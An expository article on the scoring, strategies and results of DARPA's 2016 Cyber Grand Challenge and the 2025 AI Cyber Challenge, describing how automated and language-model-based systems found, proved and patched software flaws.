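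Hardening of this kind stops an attack without removing the flaw. The long name still overflows its buffer, and the program crashes or exits when it should have rejected the input. Most of Mechanical Phish's patches would therefore not count as correct. Price and colleagues had hoped that penalties for extra memory and processor time would push the teams towards targeted repairs. But they had also padded the small test programs with an unneeded document and a calculation that read through it. The teams removed this padding and used the freed memory and processor time for hardening. Mechanical Phish also optimised the programs' code, so its patched programs often performed no worse overall than the originals.

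The machines differed most in when they installed patches. Mayhem prepared several versions of each program and tested them for speed and lost functions. If a patch slowed the program by more than 5%, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it detected a likely attack. Mayhem patched only ten programs, according to Team Shellphish. Mechanical Phish patched nearly every program within a round or two of its appearance. Its makers had expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, roughly the share contestants had crashed in the qualifier.

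Patching only in response to an attack was difficult because a machine could not easily detect whether one had succeeded. It could monitor incoming traffic and its program's crashes, but crashes did not reliably indicate exploitation, and rivals also sent decoys. Failed attacks carried no penalty, so a few machines attacked constantly. One of them guessed at the secret bytes and got them right once.

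The machines made little use of their access to each other's patches. Team Shellphish had added code to its own patches that froze a common analysis tool, and this also froze the organisers' live display. Its members did not dare run their heavier analysis on other teams' patched programs and knew of no team that did. Another machine added a buffer overflow that only appeared exploitable, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Price and colleagues found no case in which a machine exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. Most teams also avoided network filters because they could not predict how much the delay would lower their scores.

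### The results

The winner scored less than half of the 568,800 points that a machine would have earned by scoring 400 for every program in every round.

| Machine | Points | Programs it exploited | Successful attacks | Times exploited | Availability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | 160 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | 61 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | 68 | 5 |
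| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 265 | 87 | 4 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 392 | 104 | 6 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 22 | 189 | 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 210 | 127 | 7 |

The attack counts come from Team Shellphish. "Times exploited" counts each program once for every round in which at least one rival broke into it. The availability ranks come from *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a talk by Davidson, one of Xandra's builders.

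Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs and carried out the most successful attacks, but its 402 successes were worth at most about 13,400 points. Xandra had the best defence. Nguyen-Tuong, Davidson and Hiser (2018) report in *Xandra* that the machine ranked first in security, second in availability and fourth in proving flaws. Davidson counts only one program, in one round, where a rival got past Xandra's defences. Nearly all of its 61 losses must therefore have happened while it was running an unprotected version.

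Mayhem won despite ranking sixth in both attack and defence. It built its lead in the first 49 rounds, when it exploited ten programs. It made no successful attack after that, and for about the last 30 rounds it did nothing at all, because it was taking too long to receive data from the organisers. From round 50 to the end, Mayhem earned 125,028 points, within 300 of what an idle machine would have earned. Xandra, which was still working, earned 126,566 in the same period, so Mayhem's lead over it shrank only from 9,544 points to 8,006.

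The order of the other machines is less certain than it appears from the totals. In a program's first round, before any machine could install a patch, all of them should have had the same availability. But Team Shellphish found that average availability in those rounds ranged from 0.982 for its own machine to 0.999 for Jima. It calculated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest readings would make a 3.2% difference, more than the 2.9% gap between second and third place.

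The most important measure of attack is how many programs the machines exploited, which Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, put at 20 of the 82, or 24%. In at least five of the 20, a machine found a flaw that the organisers had not intended. Most of the flaws were overflows like the one in the name example. Eagle thought that only one successful attack had legitimately exploited the memory that programs claim as they run, which is harder to attack. The organisers had working attacks for flaws in the other 62 programs, but no machine exploited any of those programs.

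Crashes were much more common than exploits, so counting crashes would have greatly overstated how often attacks succeeded. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15. Some of the shortfall came from its own bugs, including a stray line of code that disabled part of its attack system for every program made up of several binaries. The gap was much wider in an earlier test of Mayhem on 37,391 Debian Linux programs. According to Brumley, Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and turned 250 of them into exploits that gave an attacker a command line.

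No machine submitted more patches than Galactica, which submitted 108. Mechanical Phish submitted 107, counting replacements, and Mayhem patched ten programs. Price and colleagues describe two further strategies without naming the teams. One machine replaced all but three of its programs, apparently whether or not anyone was attacking them, and another replaced half.

### What a machine that did nothing would have scored

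One analyst, who had played a small part in his employer's entry before the qualifier, used DARPA's score files to calculate what a machine would have earned if it had never attacked or patched anything. For each program in each round, he gave it 100 points if any machine had successfully attacked that program and 200 otherwise. Its total would have been 258,500, enough for third place and $750,000.

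He cautioned that he had not been able to audit the official scoring and had taken each round's scores on trust. He also could not count attacks that failed only because every rival had already patched. Those attacks would have worked against an idle machine, so its true score might be lower. Team Shellphish doubted there were many, since Mayhem had left most of its programs unpatched and would have remained a target. The calculation also leaves the other machines' scores unchanged, although they would have made more successful attacks against an opponent that never patched.

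Team Shellphish made its own estimate of an idle machine's score and got 255,678. This estimate was stricter because the team assumed that once anyone had exploited a program, the idle machine would lose points on it in every later round. The idle machine still came third, just ahead of the real Mechanical Phish, and the team noted that it would have won the same prize.

It also calculated what Mechanical Phish would have scored with the same attacks and different patching:

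| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch nearly every program early (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |

The best of these strategies was to use Mechanical Phish's own exploits to identify which programs were worth protecting. The reasoning was that if it could exploit a program, its rivals probably could too, or would soon copy the attack from the network traffic. The game model of Bao and colleagues led to a similar conclusion. These figures, like that model's replays, were calculated as if rivals never adapt.

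### Why patching cost so much

Downtime accounts for a large part of the lost points. Mechanical Phish lost about 17,000 points while its patches were being installed, by its makers' estimate. Davidson's figures for all seven machines separate exploited programs from unexploited ones.

| Machine | Effect of defending programs nobody exploited | Effect of defending programs someone exploited | Total |
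|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

Every machine gained points by defending programs that were successfully attacked and lost points by defending the rest. Together they gained about 49,000 points and lost about 114,000. Only Mayhem and Xandra gained more than they lost. The loss for Mechanical Phish is close to the 12,613 points its makers calculated separately.

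Patching could still improve a machine's score under these rules. An idle machine would have lost about 25,900 points to attacks over the final, while a machine that installed one flawless patch for each of the 82 programs would have lost at most 16,400 points to downtime. Installing them all before the attacks began would therefore have gained a machine as much as 9,500 points over staying idle. Xandra seems to have come closest to doing so. It lost 13,441 points on the 62 unexploited programs, about what one round of downtime for each would have taken (12,400), and its gains on the other 20 slightly exceeded that loss.

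The other machines lost more because their patches had faults. Mechanical Phish patched 78 programs but had to withdraw 17 of the patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In tests on older programs, fewer than 2% of patches had failed in these ways, so its makers had stopped checking for them. A timing error also made it submit different patches for the same program in successive rounds, and each one caused more downtime.

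In round 39 Mechanical Phish patched a program, and the measured performance of all its other patched programs collapsed, apparently because the services shared a host. It responded by withdrawing every patch it had installed. Over rounds 40 to 42 it earned 3,808 points, while an idle machine would have earned 8,700. That difference is larger than the gap between the two in the analyst's final totals.

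A machine that knew which 20 programs its rivals could exploit could have patched only those and lost far fewer points to downtime, at most 4,000. Price and colleagues therefore concluded that patching in response to attacks would have produced higher scores, and that patching in advance makes sense only where attackers can exploit a large share of the programs. Outside a contest, the calculation differs because an hour of downtime and a successful break-in have no fixed two-to-one exchange rate.

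The analyst did not think his result discredited the contest. He argued that general hardening already existed, and that DARPA wanted machines that could analyse a flaw well enough to prove it and repair it. Without the organisers' own attacks in the final, only a machine that did both could score consistently well. He took the idle machine's success as a sign of how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines still were.

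The designers were less satisfied. Price and colleagues wrote that keeping the organisers' attacks might have given teams more reason to patch and shown more of what their machines could do. This seems right, and the lack of attacks also limits the evidence. Because nobody successfully attacked 62 of the programs, the final cannot show how many of the patches on them would have stopped a competent attacker. The results show fairly clearly how rarely the machines could produce a working exploit, but much less clearly how well they could repair software.

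The final showed how quickly the machines could work when everything went well. The organisers had included recreations of famous flaws, including Heartbleed and the one exploited by the 2003 Slammer worm. Davidson reports that machines identified and patched such flaws in under five minutes.

### Mayhem against people

The human tournament at DEF CON began the next day and lasted about 48 hours. LegitBS had arranged it in the same format as DARPA's contest so that the winning machine, Mayhem, could take part. Mayhem would face the world's best players, and Walker said any finish "save last place would be shocking."

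Mayhem finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368, and the winner, Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning, had 113,555. Brumley, who also advised the winning team, called the machine competitive and noted that it had been ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. The scores are weak evidence that it was competitive, because the format gives every entrant many points just for keeping its programs running, enough that an idle machine can finish third among machines.

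Brumley describes one flaw where the Carnegie Mellon players had noticed a suspicious line of code but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit because it could track a combination of branches and memory contents too complicated for a person to follow. The players were better at deciding where to look, and they could invent kinds of attack that nobody had programmed into the machine.

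Shellphish had also qualified for the human tournament and let Mechanical Phish play alongside its members. The machine used their interactions with each program as starting points for its own search, which let it reach code deep in the program that it could not have reached alone. The combined team came tenth. More than half of the vulnerabilities it found came from Mechanical Phish building on what the people had typed.

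## How the AI Cyber Challenge was scored and how its systems worked

Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) did not attack each other, so the organisers tested the patches themselves. The seven systems worked separately on the same open-source projects. They could earn points for proving that bugs existed, patching them, and judging whether bug reports were correct. As in 2016, the teams could not intervene once the final had begun. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), they lost access to their own cloud accounts when the round opened.

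### The software and its flaws

The scored part of the final had 48 challenges based on 24 projects, 14 written in C and ten in Java, according to Zhang and colleagues. The smallest project was libexif, a library of about 16,000 lines of code that reads the information cameras store in photographs. The largest was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, with 4.9 million lines.

The challenges contained 63 known flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities but not copying them, because the originals might have been in a language model's training data. A few were real flaws that became known while the organisers were preparing the challenges. Many of the C flaws were buffer overflows like the one in the caption example. The Java flaws more often involved faulty logic, such as letting an archive write files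 outside its intended folder or letting an input cause an endless loop. Systems could also score by finding zero-days, and some challenges contained no known flaws and existed only for that purpose.

In 32 of the 48 challenges, the system received a project and a proposed change to its code. It had six hours to find and fix any flaw that the change introduced or exposed. The flaw could be in the old code. DARPA's guide gives the example of a new setting that switches on a faulty feature nobody could reach before. The caption code would have made a typical challenge of this kind. In each of two libexif challenges, a change of about 200 lines contained a buffer overflow. In the other 16 challenges, the flaws could be anywhere in the project, and the systems had 12 hours. Up to eight challenges ran at once.

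Every scored challenge came with at least one harness. The organisers took the projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, and added new projects to it where necessary. Some projects had a single harness, while nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, had 55. A flaw counted only if an input to a harness could make the program crash, so the systems did not have to work out where an attacker might get in. DARPA included five challenges without harnesses but did not score them.

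To make flaws easier to notice, the systems compiled the C projects with sanitizers, checks that stop a program as soon as it does something forbidden. A 65-byte caption might overwrite only one unimportant byte and let the program carry on, but a sanitizer would stop the program at the faulty copying step and print where it happened. Jazzer, the Java fuzzer, did a similar job for Java projects. Crashes that did not come from a sanitizer could also count, and *ATLANTIS* notes that exceptions and some timeouts did.

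Each team could spend $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on commercial language models during the final. If a team exceeded either budget, its later submissions did not count. The systems' internet access was limited to the contest's servers, the approved models and whatever they needed to build and run the projects.

### What changed after the semifinal

The semifinal in August 2024 was smaller and more restrictive than the final. DARPA lists its five projects as the Linux kernel, Jenkins, Nginx, SQLite and Apache Tika. The entrants together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Systems had four hours and $100 of language-model use for each challenge, according to *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) by Trail of Bits, the security company that built Buttercup. In the final, the model budget averaged about $940 for each of the 53 challenges. Teams could also choose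 their own cloud machines instead of using the organisers' fixed set of servers, as in the semifinal, and could train their own language models, which the semifinal rules had banned.

The more important changes were to what earned points. Under AIxCC's *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), a patch could score only if the same system had already proved that the flaw existed. With its proof, the system had to name the sanitizer that would detect the flaw and identify the change that had introduced it. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers came to see requiring proof for a patch as a mistake, because it held back systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery. In the final, systems could submit patches without proof.

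Repair had already counted for more than discovery in the semifinal, but under a different formula. Points for discovery grew logarithmically, so each further find added less, while points for repair grew in proportion to the number of successful patches. According to the guide, the emphasis on repair would help the systems gain acceptance after the contest. The semifinal also rewarded teams for handling many kinds of flaw. The final dropped that bonus and gave each kind of submission a fixed value. DARPA held three unscored practice rounds between April and June 2025 so that teams and organisers could find problems before the scored round.

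### How a submission earned points

| Submission | Points at full value |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 |
| Patch | 6 |
| Correct judgement of a bug report | 1 |
| Correct bundle | Half the combined points of the proof and patch, plus up to 3 for linking a bug report |

The first three lost value with time. DARPA's guide multiplies each by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

which falls steadily from 1 at the start of the challenge to 0.5 at the deadline. For bug reports, the clock started when the organisers sent the report.

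A bundle was a claim that two or more items concerned the same flaw, such as a patch and the proof of the flaw it fixed. Such links save a maintainer from sorting through separate findings. Linking a bug report to a proof added one point, linking it to a patch added two, and linking it to both added three. Any wrong link made the bundle's value negative, because it would waste the maintainer's time.

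The score for a challenge was the sum of all these points times an accuracy multiplier,

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. Proofs that did not reproduce a crash counted as inaccurate, as did patches that failed to build or fixed no known flaw, and wrong judgements and bundles. Two kinds of submission had no effect on r. One was a repeat proof of a flaw the system had already proved. The other was a patch that built but failed the project's tests, because developers often revise a patch after seeing test results.

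Suppose a six-hour challenge has one flaw and no bug report. A system submits a proof after one hour, when τ is 0.917, and earns 1.83 points. It submits a working patch after three hours, when τ is 0.75, and earns 4.5 points. A correct bundle linking the two adds half their combined score, or 3.17 points, for a total of 9.5. If the system could not repair the flaw, it would earn only the 1.83 points for the proof.

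If the first system had also made three inaccurate submissions, three of its six submissions would have been accurate, so r would be 0.5, the multiplier would be 0.9375 and the score would fall to 8.91. A single inaccurate submission would have lowered the score by less than 0.04 points. Because of the fourth power, occasional mistakes reduce the score only slightly, but the penalty grows quickly once most submissions are wrong.

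A failed patch could lower the score more if it was part of a bundle. If the patch in this example did not fix the flaw, it would earn nothing and the system would lose 0.92 points on the bundle. Only one of the three submissions would be accurate, which would lower the multiplier to 0.80. The system would finish with 0.74 points, less than if it had submitted only the proof.

DARPA designed the scoring to reward repair more than discovery. A correct patch submitted at the last minute earned three points, more than a proof of a vulnerability submitted immediately. Systems therefore had good reason to patch everything they could, whereas machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge often scored better by leaving a program unpatched.

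### How the organisers tested the patches

When a patch arrived, the organisers applied it to the original code, built the result and ran the project's functional tests and some of their own. After the deadline, they collected the proofs from all seven teams and added their own. They grouped these by flaw by comparing the crashes and checking which proofs a known fix would stop. A patch counted as fixing a flaw only if it stopped every proof in that flaw's group.

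These shared proofs could expose only one of the three bad patches for the caption flaw, the one that rejects a length of exactly 200. The other two stop every possible proof, so only a functional test with a suitable caption, or a person who read the patch, would reveal what they break. The rules also forbade patches that merely hid a flaw. DARPA's guide gives the example of a program that releases the same memory twice, which a system might patch by deleting every command that releases memory.

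These tests were more thorough for some flaws than for others. In an example in the guide, one flaw has five proofs, from three teams and the challenge's author, while another has a single proof from the only team that found it. A patch by that team for the second flaw would be tested only against the team's own proof. DARPA also planned further reviews after the round, and *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes the patching part of Atlantis, reports that the organisers checked submitted patches by hand.

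A patch could fix several flaws, and a system might submit overlapping patches. The organisers therefore chose the smallest set that fixed the most flaws, preferring narrow patches to broad ones and later versions to earlier ones. They counted the remaining patches as inaccurate, so a system gained nothing by submitting multiple versions of the same repair.

Unlike in 2016, no team saw or attacked another's patches. The test inputs came from systems analyzing the unpatched code. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison of the seven systems based on interviews, explains that Buttercup still checked new proofs against existing patches and submitted ones that might break other teams' patches, though it could only guess what those patches looked like. Surviving the tests shows that a patch stopped the inputs several searches had produced, which is weaker evidence than surviving an attacker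 who has read the patch.

### Two ways to find a flaw

Zhang and colleagues divide the discovery methods into two pipelines. The first is fuzzing, with help from language models. Details varied between systems, but for the caption reader it would go roughly like this:

1. The system builds the harness with a sanitizer and gives the fuzzer some sample photographs. Five teams had gathered such samples from public sources before the final.
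2. A language model reads the harness and the code behind it, then writes a short Python program that produces suitable inputs. Here the program would make a valid photograph containing the four-byte caption marker.
3. The fuzzer alters these inputs and keeps any that reach new code.
4. If the fuzzer gets stuck at some check, the model studies that check and writes an input that passes it.
5. The fuzzer makes the length byte large enough, the sanitizer stops the program, and the system submits the input if the crash looks new.

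The models usually wrote programs to generate the inputs rather than writing the inputs themselves. A program can calculate lengths and checksums that a model could easily get wrong when writing a file byte by byte.

In 2016, Mechanical Phish used symbolic execution when its fuzzer got stuck. By 2025, four systems used a language model instead, and only Atlantis also combined its fuzzers with symbolic execution. Symbolic execution solves exact equations to find an input, whereas a language model can suggest one based on what the code means and how common file formats are structured. The model may be wrong, but a wrong input does little harm because the system can test it by running it.

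In the second pipeline, a language model and conventional code-analysis tools first pick out places in the code that might contain a flaw, such as the line that copies the caption or, in Java, a call that runs operating-system commands. The system discards the unlikely ones and works out how an input could travel from the harness to each of the rest. A model then writes a Python program that produces an input meant to trigger the flaw, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Shellphish's system did this last part in two steps, first looking for an input that reached the suspicious code and then changing it until it caused a crash.

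This method suits challenges about a small change, since there is much less code to check. It can also produce many false alarms. Requiring a proof filtered these out before they reached a maintainer, but it also filtered out real flaws that the model could not trigger.

Each pipeline could use the other's results. For example, a model might produce a photograph with the right marker and a 60-byte caption, which reaches the faulty code but does not overflow the buffer. If the system passes this failed attempt to the fuzzer, the fuzzer can cause the crash by changing one byte. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Shellphish's system also passed information from the fuzzer to the model, so that the model could work from inputs the fuzzer had found.

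All seven systems submitted new proofs immediately because a proof earned fewer points the later it arrived. They still tried to recognise duplicates. A duplicate did not hurt accuracy, but only the last proof of each flaw counted, so a late duplicate replaced an earlier proof with one worth fewer points.

### The repair loop

Once it had a proof, a system usually went through the following steps:

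1. Find the cause. The crash report names the line that copied the caption, but the mistake is the size of the buffer, which may be set in another file.
2. Write a patch, using the crash report and whatever related code the model asks to see.
3. Rebuild the project with the patch in place.
4. Run the proof again and check that it no longer causes a crash.
5. Run the project's own tests, if there are any.

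If a step failed, the system sent the error message back to the model for another attempt. Four systems used a separate agent (a language model that can use tools and decide on its next step) to search for the cause. In the others, the agent that wrote the patch also did this search.

Rebuilding could take much of the time. Wireshark took about eight minutes to build on a 128-core server, so a system that needed five attempts would spend about 40 minutes on building. Shellphish's system and Atlantis both reduced this time by reusing parts of earlier builds.

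Kim and colleagues call a patch plausible if it builds, stops the proof of vulnerability from working and passes the tests. Because no automatic check could establish that such a patch was also correct, they designed their system mainly to produce plausible ones. Some teams also asked a language model whether the patch removed the cause of the bug, or fuzzed the patched program for a while to see whether it still crashed.

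### Atlantis and Buttercup

Team Atlanta built Atlantis on the idea that any method that finds something the others miss is worth including. It had one set of discovery tools for C, another for Java and a third that worked on both, all running independently and sharing promising inputs. *ATLANTIS* reports that the team planned to spend 37% of its $50,000 model budget on the tools for both languages, 25% on patching, 19% each on the C and Java tools, and 1% on judging bug reports. The team set aside a fifth of its cloud budget for overhead. The rest paid for about 1,500 processor cores on each 12-hour challenge and 3,000 on each six-hour one, or 18,000 core-hours in both cases.

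One of the shared tools used a language model to analyze a harness and write a formal description of the inputs it accepts. Atlantis then used the description to generate inputs and to alter them without breaking their format. Other tools steered the fuzzer towards chosen parts of the code.

Atlantis had eight patching agents, including two existing open-source ones, Aider and SWE-agent. Kim and colleagues explain that the system accepted the first plausible patch from any agent, which was simpler than comparing candidates and kept working if some of the machines failed. But some agents could quickly produce bad patches that deleted a function or made it return early, and if all the agents had run at once, these patches would often have been accepted first. Each worker machine therefore ran the agents one after another, starting with those that had most often been right during development.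 Machines working in parallel used models from different companies, so that one company's usage limits could not stop them all.

To avoid repairing the same flaw twice, Atlantis tested every new crash against its existing patches. If a patch stopped the crash, the system treated both crashes as coming from the same flaw and did not create another patch. A new patch replaced an older one if it also stopped every crash the older one had stopped. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this rule could favor sprawling patches that cover several unrelated flaws.

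Atlantis was also the only system to run a language model that its team had trained further for the contest. The model chose which pieces of code a patching agent needed.

Trail of Bits took a more economical approach with Buttercup. Its engineers broke the work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. They avoided expensive reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they believed a mid-range model would be good enough if each task was small and clear. At the results ceremony, AIxCC listed Trail of Bits' most-used models as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, while Team Atlanta's list included the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Buttercup still made over 100,000 requests to its models, according to Trail of Bits (2025).

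Buttercup relied on models to write starting inputs for its fuzzers and to produce crashing inputs directly. It left the agent writing the inputs to decide which code looked vulnerable, whereas Atlantis first drew up a list of suspect code. For repairs, one agent found the cause, another chose a strategy and a third wrote the patch. A fourth examined any failure and advised the others on what to change. Buttercup could test a patch against up to 15 proofs of a flaw for each sanitizer, in case the first proof showed only part of the problem.

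### RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain

Theori gave language models much more control in RoboDuck, which centred on a database of suspected bugs. Language models and Meta's code-analysis tool Infer filled the database, and Trail of Bits put the number of suspects in the thousands. Examining each one at length would have been expensive, so RoboDuck could instead ask a model for a short verdict and use the probability the model assigned to that verdict to rank the suspects.

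Agents then investigated the more promising ones. They could read code, run a debugger and see which parts of the program an input had reached. When a challenge concerned a change to the code, two agents studied the change in parallel. One looked only at files that the compiler would use, so it had less irrelevant material to consider. The other looked at the complete change, so it was less likely to miss something. The agent that wrote patches could ask another agent about the code, so it didn't have to keep the details of the search in its own working memory.

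FuzzingBrain, from a team led by Texas A&M University, had a simpler structure and relied on a variety of strategies. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 of them, ten for finding flaws and 13 for patching them, each in its own Python program. About 100 virtual machines ran these programs in parallel. If one company's model failed or was overloaded, the system tried the next one on its list. Language models wrote over 90% of FuzzingBrain's own code, according to Zhang and colleagues.

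Conventional fuzzing played a small part. Each worker ran a standard fuzzer in the same folder as the language-model strategies, and the fuzzer used model-generated inputs that did not cause a crash as starting points. The models produced so many of these inputs that the system deleted every one after ten minutes. Atlantis, by comparison, ran several kinds of fuzzer, including some its team wrote.

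A separate service showed the models which functions a harness could reach and returned at most 20 routes to each. By default it followed chains of up to 50 function calls in C and ten in Java, because flaws in C projects had often been buried deeper in the practice rounds.

To recognise duplicate proofs, FuzzingBrain first compared the lines where the program had crashed. If the lines differed, it gave both crash reports to three language models and treated the proofs as duplicates if at least two models classified them that way. It submitted at most five patches for each flaw. RoboDuck also used language models to group similar crashes, while the other five systems used fixed rules.

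### The other three systems

Shellphish's system, Artiphishell, used the widest range of techniques. It had 53 components and a purpose-built platform to start them and pass information between them. One component had a language model write a grammar for a program's inputs and extend it whenever the fuzzer failed to reach some part of the code. Another annotated the program to guide the fuzzer toward internal changes worth pursuing. Artiphishell also had the most cautious patching process, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting a patch.

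BugBuster, by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, found flaws mainly through conventional fuzzing and program analysis and used language models to write starting inputs. Its single patching agent tried 16 combinations of model settings and background information. The team also looked for individual patches that fixed two or more bugs, even seemingly unrelated ones, which reduced the number of submissions.

Lacrosse was an updated version of a system from almost ten years earlier. A program written in Lisp distributed work among several hundred fuzzing agents. Several language models voted on which parts of the code looked vulnerable, and Lacrosse wrote patches for those parts without first trying to produce inputs that would crash them. It used cheap models for patching first and moved on to more expensive ones if they failed.

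### Judging bug reports

During the final, the organisers sent out 13 bug reports in the format that code-analysis tools use. Eight described real flaws and five did not. Maintainers also have to separate real flaws from false alarms when such a tool produces a long list of warnings.

Atlantis, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain relied mainly on proofs. If one of their proofs caused a crash that matched the report, they marked the report correct, and otherwise they usually gave no answer. This made them unlikely to confirm a false report, but they could not reject one, because failing to cause a crash does not show that the code is safe. Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse used a language model to assess reports, so they could mark them correct or incorrect. RoboDuck compared each report with its database of suspected vulnerabilities and answered "incorrect" if it found no match. If new evidence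 appeared, it changed its answer, and the first answer counted as an inaccurate submission.

### Patches without a proof

Some flaws are easier to find than to trigger. A model might quickly detect that the caption code never checks a length, yet fail to build a photograph that gets past all the earlier checks. Under the semifinal rules, finding the flaw without triggering it earned no points. In the final, the system could still submit a patch, which would earn up to six points if it stopped the proofs that other teams or the organisers had for the flaw.

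RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse submitted some patches without a proof. With no crash report to guide the repair and no proof to test it with, they could check only that the patch built and, in most cases, passed the project's tests. All three delayed these patches, hoping to find a proof first. In a six-hour challenge, the delay cut the maximum score for a correct patch to 5.63 points for RoboDuck, 4.5 for FuzzingBrain and 3.25 for Lacrosse. The table, based on the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, shows how the seven systems handled the risk of submitting a bad patch.

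| System | Proofs rerun before submitting a patch | Checks beyond building and testing | Patches without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | All | Review by a language model | No |
| Buttercup | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None | No |
| RoboDuck | All | None | After 45 minutes |
| FuzzingBrain | Up to 5 | Model review and 25 seconds of fuzzing, only for patches without a proof | After half the time |
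| Artiphishell | Up to 20 per flaw | Model review and 5 minutes of fuzzing | No |
| BugBuster | All | None, and it skipped the project's tests | No |
| Lacrosse | One | None | 30 minutes before the deadline |

FuzzingBrain tried this only if it had found no proof by the halfway point, and it submitted at most three such patches per challenge. The scoring formula made this worth trying. If the system had no other points on the challenge, wrong patches could not lower its score, because the multiplier had no points to reduce. If one of three patches submitted at halfway was right, the score was 4.5 × 0.80, or 3.6 points, nearly twice the value of the fastest possible proof.

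RoboDuck also submitted patches without a proof, or guesses, on challenges where it had already scored. Trail of Bits reports that Theori modeled these patches mathematically and allowed up to two of them for every patch backed by a proof. In the six-hour example, adding two wrong guesses to the three accurate submissions would lower the score from 9.5 to 9.26, while a correct guess about another flaw would add at least three points before the multiplier. On those figures, guessing raises the score on average even if only one guess in twenty is right, provided the guesses are spread evenly across challenges. Ten wrong guesses on that one challenge would have lowered its score by over a third.

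Team Atlanta had built the same ability into Atlantis and switched it off before the final to protect its accuracy.

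## What the 2025 final recorded

The seven systems together found 54 of the flaws planted in the final and patched 43 of them. Published accounts agree on those counts but use different totals for the planted flaws, because the organisers later recounted and lowered the total from 70 to 63. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Carney's slides for the August 2025 ceremony, used 70, which gives rates of 77% found and 61% patched. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reported the same rates. DARPA now gives 86% and 68%, ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* carries the same correction, and Zhang and colleagues also use 63.

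Neither agency said which seven flaws dropped out. They may have been in the five challenges that had no harnesses. The slides counted those five among the final's 53 challenges, but they earned no points.

DARPA's corrected page still contains a small error. It states that teams "patched 68% of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 43 flaws they patched were 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems identified. The 25% given for the semifinal in the same sentence is also a share of all the flaws.

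| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The rates rose steeply in a year, but the quality of the systems was not the only difference between the two events. The final had longer deadlines, larger budgets and mostly different software, and it accepted patches without a proof. The semifinal totals, however, had the advantage of combining the work of many more entrants, since DARPA tested nearly 40 systems on the same five projects. Eleven of the 15 semifinal patches were for C code and four were for Java. DARPA reported similar success rates for the two languages in the final.

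All these totals count a flaw if any system found or patched it, so they overstate what one system could do. Trail of Bits counted 28 flaws found and 19 patches for Buttercup, which finished second. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* also gives 28 flaws, six of them zero-days, for the system that finished fourth. The joint total is a reasonable guide to what several attackers with different tools might find, but a maintainer who runs one system should expect less.

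### The zero-days

The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not known about. The slides listed 18, six in C projects and 12 in Java. One of the C flaws was in systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, whose maintainers independently found and fixed it at about the same time. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws, three of them without a proof, and none of the C flaws.

Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct zero-days in ten projects, 12 of them patched. A summary on daily.dev of a post by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives 27 confirmed flaws. The total probably grew as people worked through the reports. OpenSSF had brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which chose the security firm Ada Logics to help separate the real flaws from the planted ones and get the real ones fixed.

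On the later count, the systems patched 48% of the real flaws they found and 80% of the planted flaws they found. Twelve patches for real flaws are too few to establish how large the difference is, but the gap is a reason not to expect the 80% rate to hold for real flaws. Nobody can calculate what share of the real flaws the systems found, because nobody knows how many the projects contained.

The zero-days also varied in how much they would help an attacker. Ten of the 25 were in C, including an overflow in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and another in Wireshark. Most of the Java flaws let an input exhaust a program's memory or the stack space it uses for nested function calls, which can stop a service but does not give an attacker control of the computer.

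### Why Atlantis won

Atlantis scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Buttercup's 219.4. The category scores below come from Zhang and colleagues and already include penalties for inaccurate submissions.

| System | Proofs | Patches | Bug reports | Bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
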